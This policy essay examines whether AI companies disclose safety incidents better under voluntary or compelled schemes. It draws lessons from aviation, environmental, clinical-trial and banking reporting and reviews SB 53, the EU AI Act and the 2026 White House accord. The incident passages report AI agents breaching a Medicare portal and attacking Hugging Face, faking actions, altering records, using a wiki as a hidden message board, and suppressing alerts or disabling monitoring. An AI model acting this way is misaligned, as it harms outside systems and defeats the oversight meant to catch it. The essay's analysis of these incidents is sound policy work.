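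Even a minor disclosure may be a sign that a company polices itself effectively. Toffel and Short examined this possibility in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008). In the version published in 2011, they found that companies that disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators had meanwhile shifted inspections away from them. That was a sensible use of inspectors' time in this case, but if a regulator always rewarded disclosure with less scrutiny, a company could report a small violation to draw attention away from a large one.

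### Clinical trial results that arrive late or never

A legal duty to report does not ensure that everyone reports. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and submit the results within a year of the trial's main completion date. Because the trials are registered publicly, anyone can work out which results are overdue.

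*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a 2020 paper in *The Lancet* by Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, analysed monthly downloads of the register's data from March 2018 to September 2019. It found 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of them (40.9%) on time and 2,686 (63.8%) when late reports were included. Compliance had not improved since July 2018.

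The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any when the paper appeared. The Food and Drug Administration issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. In 2022, the health department's inspector general examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health and found that the results of 37 were late or missing.

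Sponsors who missed reporting deadlines were therefore likely to be discovered but very unlikely to be punished. Publishing a list of overdue reports may likewise embarrass an AI company without making it file them.

In the study, commercial sponsors complied better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and sponsors that ran many trials complied much better than those that ran few. This is encouraging for AI regulators because frontier developers, like other large companies, can easily afford staff whose job is to meet reporting deadlines.

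### Banks that report too much

Heavy fines for failing to report can lead companies to report too much. Banks must report transactions that they suspect involve money laundering or other crimes, and regulators can punish them severely for missing one. Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) models a bank that monitors transactions and decides which to report, and a government agency that uses the reports to choose what to investigate. In the model, if the fine for failing to report is too high, the bank protects itself by reporting transactions it does not find very suspicious, and the agency struggles to find the important ones.

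A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose a bank has three groups of transactions:

- 100 that each have a 50% chance of being criminal;
- 900 with a 5% chance;
- 9,000 with a 0.5% chance.

Each report costs the bank $1,000. The bank will report a transaction when the chance that it is criminal, multiplied by the expected fine for missing it, is more than $1,000. The agency has time to investigate 100 reports and can't tell from the reports which transactions are the most suspicious.

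| Expected fine for a missed crime | Reports | Crimes among them | Crimes found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 95 | 9.5 |
| $1 million | 10,000 | 140 | 1.4 |

The highest fine produces the most complete reporting but the fewest discoveries. The agency would do as well by picking transactions at random, because the reports no longer show which 100 transactions the bank considers most suspicious.

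Takáts found the available evidence consistent with his model and suggested lowering the fines or charging banks a fee for each report. The fee would make banks take account of the investigators' time. In the example, a $5,000 fee would raise the cost of a report to $6,000. With a fine of $100,000, the bank would then report only transactions with more than a 6% chance of being criminal, and the agency would again receive the 100 most useful reports.

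The model understates the usefulness of reports if investigators can read and rank them, or search them later for a particular name. American agencies do search their database by name, so a report that nobody reads when it arrives can still help with a later case. But the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects the reports, received about 4.6 million in the 2023 financial year, or some 12,600 a day.

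Banks report too much, and many clinical trial sponsors break the law on reporting. Opponents of AI reporting laws expect a different failure, in which companies comply only minimally. The nanomaterials rule comes closest to that, since companies can satisfy it without running any safety tests, but EPA wrote the rule to allow this.

### What separates success from failure

The schemes differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of any one feature, but some patterns stand out.

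| Scheme | Who receives reports | Protection for the reporter | Potential reporters | Chance of being found out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanomaterials programme (voluntary) | Regulator | Trade secrets kept confidential | Hundreds of companies | Low | About 10% of materials reported |
| Nanomaterials rule (compelled) | Regulator | Trade secrets kept confidential | Unknown | Unknown | 27 reports in three years |
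| AIS (voluntary) | Cyber defence agency | Shield from lawsuits | Thousands of organisations | Low | Participants down 56% in two years |
| ASRS (voluntary) | NASA | Names removed; limited immunity | Hundreds of thousands of people | Moderate | 106,087 reports in 2023 |
| EPA Audit Policy (voluntary) | Regulator | Lower penalties | Thousands of companies | Higher after an inspection | Mainly minor violations |
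| Clinical trials (compelled) | Public register | None | Thousands of sponsors | High, but fines rare | 41% on time |
| Suspicious transactions (compelled) | Financial crime agency | Shield from customers' lawsuits | Thousands of institutions | Moderate, with large fines | Millions of reports a year |

Compulsory reporting schemes have not consistently worked better than voluntary ones. ASRS receives more than 100,000 voluntary reports a year, while the nanomaterials rule, which makes reporting mandatory, brings in about nine. The benefit to the reporter seems to matter more. A pilot who reports may avoid a suspension, and a chemical maker that files an advance notice can start production. Companies that answered EPA's voluntary request for information on nanomaterials gained little and drew the regulator's attention.

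Who receives a report matters most when the reporter has done something wrong. Pilots needed to report to a body other than the FAA because they were admitting mistakes that the FAA could punish. A company describing an ordinary nanomaterial had much less wrongdoing to admit, so having a separate body collect those reports would probably have achieved little.

ASRS is also a poor argument for relying on voluntary reports alone. Its immunity excludes accidents, which aircraft operators must report separately to the National Transportation Safety Board. The voluntary scheme collects reports of near misses and small errors that would be hard to define in law, while investigators with legal powers handle the crashes. The two have operated together for half a century, so a duty to report the worst events need not stop people from volunteering information about lesser ones.

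### How a handful of AI companies changes the problem

Removing names from incident reports protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but it would hardly hide an AI developer, because only a few companies train frontier models. A report detailed enough to be useful would often reveal whose model was involved through the model's abilities, the tools it used or the date of the event. Officials would therefore usually know who sent a report, so a safe harbour for AI companies would have to rely mainly on limits to what officials can do with it.

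Thousands of AI company employees could report to a neutral body, much as pilots report to NASA. Immunity from government penalties helps pilots because they mainly fear the regulator, but AI researchers are more likely to fear their employers. They would need protection against being fired or sued for revealing trade secrets, and the small size of many research teams would make them easy to identify.

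A voluntary scheme is also fragile when it covers few companies. AIS lost most of its volume largely because one agency stopped contributing. If one of five AI developers stopped talking to officials, the officials would lose a fifth of their sources and perhaps all their information about the most capable model.

Regular inspection, however, is much easier when there are only a few companies. EPA cannot regularly visit every factory, but a team that inspected one AI developer a month could visit each of five developers more than twice a year. If Short and Toffel are right about the effect of recent inspections, these visits could encourage companies to report their own incidents, at a modest cost to the government. The inspectors would need access to internal records, because a tour of the offices would reveal very little.

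Even five companies could flood officials with reports, because their systems generate so many warnings. If a law imposed large fines for failing to report any "potential" incident, Anthropic, for example, might send officials the 100,000 or so records that its automated review flags each week instead of the 50 or so that reach a human. A narrower definition of a serious incident, with smaller penalties for honest misjudgements about borderline cases, would reduce the incentive to over-report.

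AI companies could also provide the data to calculate an incident rate, which ASRS cannot. A pilot's mistake may leave no record except the pilot's memory, but a developer can log every action its agents take. If the developer reported how many runs it had searched and how many incidents it found, officials could track the rate over time, provided they checked a sample of the logs themselves.

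## What the first laws compelling AI companies to report have produced

The US government was the first to compel reports from AI developers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents make demands of industry for national defence. In January 2024, the White House announced that it had used the act to make developers report the required information to the Commerce Department. That September, the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

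The government does not seem to have published the reports or revealed how many it received, so outsiders can't judge whether the reports contained more than companies had already volunteered. The order lasted less than fifteen months, while the voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 stayed in effect after the change of president.

A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, but the federal government may still override state AI laws. Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking them, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The California Department of Justice's press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI.

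### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Summaries by Brookings and in the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* list what these large developers must do:

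- publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish any changes within 30 days;
- publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the time they release it;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public;
- send the same office an assessment of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models every three months.

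A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

SB 53 leaves much of the content to the companies. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to describe whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that developers can also include the transparency report in a larger document, such as a system card. For a company that already published a framework and long system cards, the law mainly made existing practice mandatory.

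SB 53 still helps with timeliness. If it had been in force and covered Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, Google and xAI would probably have broken the law by publishing their model cards late. OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would also have mattered less, because the law defines frontier models by computing power.

SB 53 also bans companies from lying about catastrophic risks and requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it dropped the policy's unconditional pledge to pause development. Separating the two documents is ordinary legal caution, but the state can enforce only the promises in the compliance framework.

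The penalties are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to face all the duties and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The chance of discovery may also be low. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

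Whistleblower protection is important to mandatory reporting. California's SB 53 forbids companies from punishing employees who report violations or serious dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. But the new protections apply only to staff whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on older, more general laws.

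### Whether California required reports of the 2026 incidents

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous AI systems as examples of what companies would have to report. The statute's definition is much narrower. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

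- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

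OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal fits none of these. It injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and there is no public evidence that the model deceived OpenAI. A 15-day deadline would have required OpenAI to report the breach by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to an office in California that had no duty to warn the Australians.

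The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case. Nobody was hurt, but some of the agents had faked actions and altered records, and they were taking a test of hacking skill, not one meant to provoke deception. A lawyer could argue that this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The deadline would have made little difference, since OpenAI announced the attack the day after tracing it to its own agents.

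SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a broader definition. It would have covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It also set a 72-hour reporting deadline. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower law was a mistake. OpenAI has since acknowledged a gap too. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company asked the state to require monitoring for this kind of conduct during training and evaluation.

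A required report need not contain much. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, it must include the date and nature of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. A company could fit this on one page, whereas OpenAI's voluntary technical report on Hugging Face ran to 38 pages. California can pass incident reports to the federal government, but the law exempts them from public-records requests (California Legislature). The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027, so the public does not yet know how many reports the office has received.

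Two other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The shorter deadline will achieve little if New York interprets "incident" as narrowly as California has. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. These could show whether companies follow their published frameworks. California mostly relies on journalists and whistleblowers to find that out.

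### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until a year later. All developers of such models must prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, as summarised in Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

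Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could have to pay €300 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation in California.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the law. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, but the law still applies to it. The law requires companies to report incidents "without undue delay", while the code gives signatories five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and between two and fifteen days for other kinds of harm.

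#### Whether the duty covers models in testing

It is less clear whether the law covered the incidents of 2026. Under the law, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The attack on Hugging Face might count as serious harm to property. But the law also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites lawyers who argue that this exemption covers the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

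The exemption fits the Medicare breach well, because the model was experimental and the affected system was in Australia. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, as well as a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the Commission's inquiry into the attacks the first enforcement test of these rules.

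Officials in Brussels said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before making them public, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. This means the Commission knew about the Hugging Face attack by 21 July at the latest, about a day after OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. Australia waited 29 days for a similar notice.

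The approaching enforcement powers may have encouraged this speed, but both companies were about to publish the news anyway. A later case is harder to judge because the filing date is not public. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used a German wiki as a message board, but ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reported that a spokesman would not say when it had arrived. Four outside researchers had published an investigation of the episode, which involved 3,103 agents. If OpenAI filed the report only after learning of their work, officials learned nothing from it that they could not have read in the published investigation.

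### The Commission's binding requests

The Commission first used its new powers on 29 August 2026, when it sent developers two sets of questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Commission's AI Office. The requests are legally binding, and the Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

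More than 30 summaries were missing over a year after the duty to publish them began, which is a poor result for a compulsory disclosure. Some of the companies may not have broken the law, because developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties started. Still, much as with clinical trials, many companies had not published the information while nobody was enforcing the rule.

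OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents. According to Constantin, Euronews reported that the office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The case is close to a direct comparison of voluntary and compelled disclosure, because the same regulator sought information from the same companies about the same events under both.

The first reporting laws have so far produced replies from companies, but have not given the European Commission a complete picture. Virkkunen told reporters on 9 November that all the companies had answered the August questions, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. But on 6 November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were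 involved and what the companies had changed since. It had received incident reports, but had learned of some cases from the press.

Another reason for the gaps, Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), is that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A legal duty to report can't fix this unless it also requires companies to monitor their agents and search their records. The Commission has not published the companies' answers and does not seem to have fined anyone by early December.

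### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. An OpenAI spokesman told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

California's complaint against OpenAI says the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. OpenAI had left the figure out of months of blog posts and reports, and apparently provided it because of legal pressure.

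California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office and would continue to do so. No court has tested the allegations.

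This is the clearest alleged example of minimal compliance by an AI company, but it may not predict how companies will treat routine reports. A company that expects a lawsuit has a strong incentive to hand over as little as the law allows. The same company may disclose more in a quarterly filing, particularly if the official who reads it doesn't plan to sue.

The suit rests on consumer protection law and public nuisance (Reuters, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*), not on a failure to report under SB 53. Both are general legal tools that long predate frontier AI. In this case they seem to have given the state more information about incidents than its new AI law, whose definition excluded the main incident.

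The lawsuit may also make developers more cautious about what they volunteer, because Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. The complaint cites the company's October report that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and research it published a month later showing that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that publishing such findings is dangerous. The state needs to be able to punish reckless testing, but it could promise not to use a prompt, voluntary report as evidence and still prove the same facts in other ways.

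### How compelled filings compare with earlier disclosures

| Information | What companies volunteered before | What the laws added | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policies | Frameworks from most leading US developers | Yearly reviews, prompt notice of changes, a ban on false statements | Public, but with few standards for content |
| Reports on new models | System cards, some of them late | A deadline at release | Companies can reuse their system cards |
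| Internal use | Occasional accounts, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI | Confidential reports to California every three months | Quality unknown |
| Incidents | Notices that often came weeks or months late | Deadlines in California and the EU | Several reports to the EU; number in California unknown |
| Training data | Little | A public summary in the EU | Missing from more than 30 companies in August |
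| Answers to officials' questions | Documents that the AI Office found insufficient | Binding requests and subpoenas | Replies to the EU under review; California alleges obstruction |

The record behind this table is very short, because SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months and the Commission's enforcement powers for four. No published study seems to compare the first SB 53 frameworks with the companies' earlier policies.

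The reports on internal use are probably the most valuable new information, but they are confidential, so only California officials can judge their quality. They could do so by comparing old filings with later events. SB 53 requires companies to consider whether a model could evade oversight during internal use, as Diario TI notes. If OpenAI's filings from before July dismissed that danger in a few standard sentences, the state has strong evidence of minimal compliance. Officials could also check whether Anthropic's filings mentioned Model 2 before the company disclosed it in August.

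Defenders of voluntary cooperation predict that under a reporting law, companies will file little and volunteer less. The EU's missing summaries and California's complaint are some evidence that companies file little, but there is almost no evidence that they volunteer less. SB 53 clearly did not stop companies from volunteering information. Since it took effect, Anthropic has published its risk reports, OpenAI has set up a procedure for disclosing misalignment, and three more companies have agreed to testing by CAISI. The incidents of last summer may explain much of this openness, and disclosure might have grown even faster without the law.

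Companies can also fight a disclosure law in court. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a separate California law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Such a challenge is probably more likely when a law requires publication than when it requires a confidential report, which keeps trade secrets hidden from competitors.

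### Detailed rules or broad principles

Detailed rules specify exactly what a company must report, and a small agency can easily check whether it has done so. But a company can follow every rule and still leave out what matters. California's definition of a critical safety incident, for example, does not include a model breaking into someone else's computers. Legislators could add that, but the next serious incident may be one that nobody has thought to list.

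Legislators could instead write a broad principle. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, requires the firms it regulates to tell it anything it would reasonably expect to know. Under a duty like that, OpenAI could hardly have claimed that its agents' attacks on Medicare and Hugging Face were not worth reporting. But a broad duty depends on officials who can recognise an inadequate report, ask the right questions and explain what they expect. Otherwise companies will decide for themselves what matters, as they do under a voluntary system, or report everything to be safe, as banks do.

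SB 53 sets a narrow rule for reporting incidents and a broad duty for companies to explain how they manage risk. The incident rule did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The duty to explain may work better, but only if California can tell a thoughtful framework from an empty one. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the state still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports, and that it needs stronger ways to assess AI systems. Bonta's office has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to the lawyers Hirst and Hossain.

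Governments will find it difficult to hire experts, because AI companies want the same people. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the paper's advisory group has joined OpenAI. The EU has more expertise to draw on, including a scientific panel of 60 experts. Its AI Office can also evaluate a model if the company's answers are inadequate. SB 53 doesn't give California's officials that power.

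## Positions and proposals of companies, officials and researchers

Congress could give federal officials the powers that California lacks, but President Trump opposes AI legislation and prefers to let companies regulate themselves. All sides have an interest in the outcome. Executives know best what their companies leave out of their disclosures, but a badly written law would hurt them most. Officials receive information in private that the public does not, but an administration that has chosen self-regulation wants it to look successful. Researchers and campaigners have less money at stake, though they mostly see only what companies publish.

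### The case for staying voluntary

After meeting technology executives on 29 September 2026, Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and said AI models were too complex for outsiders to get into easily. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with anyone who misused them. Duball also reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson believes technological change has "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas of an earlier House task force.

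These are good reasons for Congress to avoid writing detailed technical tests into law. They are weaker reasons against requiring incident reports, because an official can understand that a model broke into a government website without knowing how the model works. Complexity also makes it harder for officials to notice what a voluntary report leaves out. The agencies Trump listed pursue criminals and spies, but in the incidents of 2026 the AI agents were working on tasks their developers had set.

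Juan Londoño, the Cato Institute analyst who warned that officials might use early access against companies they dislike, called the new voluntary arrangements a positive step in many ways but said they left other questions unanswered (Londoño 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Because Cato generally opposes regulation, his reservations are more informative than his approval.

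Executives at the meeting were more enthusiastic. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, saw no conflict between innovation and safety. His company earned more when developers trained more models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the agreement they had just signed a start and said the companies would do more.

### What the Joint Commitment asks for

The agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, fits on one page. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

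1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

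None of these layers includes reporting to the government. The auditor's findings go to the board, and officials learn only what the company passes on. The commitment could still improve visibility indirectly by helping the company notice incidents, which it must do before it can report them. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, which happened during training, the stage the first layer covers.

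Outsiders will find the audits hard to compare. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement names no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. One auditor might attack a company's monitoring system a thousand times and count the failures, while another reads the company's policies and interviews its staff, and both could conclude that the controls work. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which would help if they made the standards public.

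Companies also differ in which voluntary arrangements they join. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft does have a testing agreement with CAISI, while Meta signed the accord but has no such agreement.

Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". The commitment's text leaves open the possibility that legislators will one day turn its four steps into law.

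The public can check whether each company meets the target of hiring an auditor by the end of December, but not what the auditor finds. False reassurance may be a greater drawback than the fees, which are trivial for companies of this size. Before any auditor had reported, Zuckerberg wrote that the commitment should give people "more confidence" in the technology.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

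Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a more demanding promise on 12 September. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could make disclosures timelier and easier to check. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack arrived after it was over. An evaluator already working inside OpenAI could have asked about the agents' unauthorised message boards while the agents were still using them. But the benefit to a government would depend on whether evaluators could speak to officials without the company's permission and whether the company could remove them.

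OpenAI had acted on its pledge by 19 November. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz described the result as "somewhat embedded evaluators", which suggests their access is limited. Anthropic does not seem to have published a comparable account of its arrangements.

The evaluators need access to some of the company's most valuable secrets, which creates a security risk. They may also become reluctant to criticise people they work beside every day. Regularly replacing them would make this less likely, but few people have the necessary skills.

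### The Super Intelligence Force's call for incident reports

In early October, Trump created a task force to decide how the government should handle AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to reach its conclusions.

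The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the force's vice chairs, will build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards).

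A dedicated channel would help with timeliness and should prevent a repeat of the Australian case, in which OpenAI's email went unread for about 36 hours. The warning may have some effect even without a law, because the companies want federal contracts and favorable policy. But the leaders did not say how long a delay is too long, so a company could still claim, as OpenAI did in Australia, that it needed weeks to check the facts. The force could easily remove that excuse by publishing a deadline.

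Companies may not trust the people who receive their reports. Michael works for the Pentagon, which labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Anthropic has reason to be careful about what it tells a Pentagon official, as pilots do with a regulator that can punish them.

The force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, and it does not seem to have opened the reporting system by early December. The Justice Department announced a related task force on 5 November, but Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters. This second task force may catch people who steal or abuse AI, but it was not set up to uncover information that developers do not disclose.

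### Why developers have asked for a law

Some companies that benefit from voluntary disclosure have argued against relying on it. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025), Anthropic proposed legally requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards. Several leading developers already published these voluntarily, but Anthropic wanted to ensure that the disclosures "could not be withdrawn in the future as models become more powerful".

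On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, Reuters reported. Seven weeks earlier, it had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. It also emailed Services Australia about the Medicare breach on 9 September, US time. No law had prevented it from reporting the breach earlier.

Anthropic then wrote a federal bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a November summary by the law firm Baker Botts, shows how much the company's position had changed.

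| | Anthropic's proposal, July 2025 | Anthropic's draft bill, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Possibly those with about $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Those training very large models, with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |
| Public documents | Safety frameworks and system cards | Safety plans and reports on new models |
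| Reports to government | None listed | Major safety incidents, to the Commerce Department |
| Outside checks | None; companies certify their own compliance | Regular reviews by evaluators registered with the department |
| State laws | States could adopt the proposal themselves | Overrides some state laws |

(The size limits in the last column come from a framework that Anthropic published in June and that the bill puts into legal form.)

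The bill's most important change would be to require registered evaluators to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. METR, by contrast, had to negotiate with companies over what it could publish. The requirement would make disclosure timelier and easier to check, although companies might become more guarded with evaluators who could report them.

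Under the bill, the government could act on what it learned only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge that a model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No incident disclosed so far has done that much harm, so for now the bill would mainly affect what officials know.

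#### Possible motives

Sincere concern probably explains part of this shift. Anthropic made its first proposal a year before it disclosed any breaches by its own models, and the president, who would have to sign such a law, opposes one. If the company had only wanted to avoid conflict, it could have praised self-regulation instead.

But both companies would also gain from replacing state laws with a national one. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A single set of rules is cheaper to follow, and it could free companies from stricter state requirements. If the final bill did not cover internal deployment, for example, and ended California's quarterly reports on it, officials would lose one of their few regular sources of information about unreleased models.

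The legal certainty of a clear federal law probably also appeals to companies. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and a company that follows such a law may find it easier to defend itself against those claims.

There is less evidence that Anthropic wants to burden smaller rivals. It raised its suggested revenue limit from about $100 million to $500 million, which would exempt more of them. Smaller developers have instead complained about a voluntary arrangement, the White House's testing framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that they were unhappy about its secrecy, a problem that a statute, which the public can read, would not have.

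A company that drafts its own reporting duty can word it to exclude the events it would least like to report. Legislators could guard against this by checking whether each draft would have covered the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face attack.

### Proposals from senators and researchers

The Future of Life Institute's July index is some of the best evidence for a legal duty, because the firmest promises to notify governments that it found were those that implemented laws. The institute also campaigns against superintelligence, so its aims go well beyond better reporting.

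The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, for which federal testers run crash tests, publish the results and set safety standards. AI is harder to oversee than the comparison suggests in one respect, because a company can keep its most capable model to itself, whereas officials can test any car on sale.

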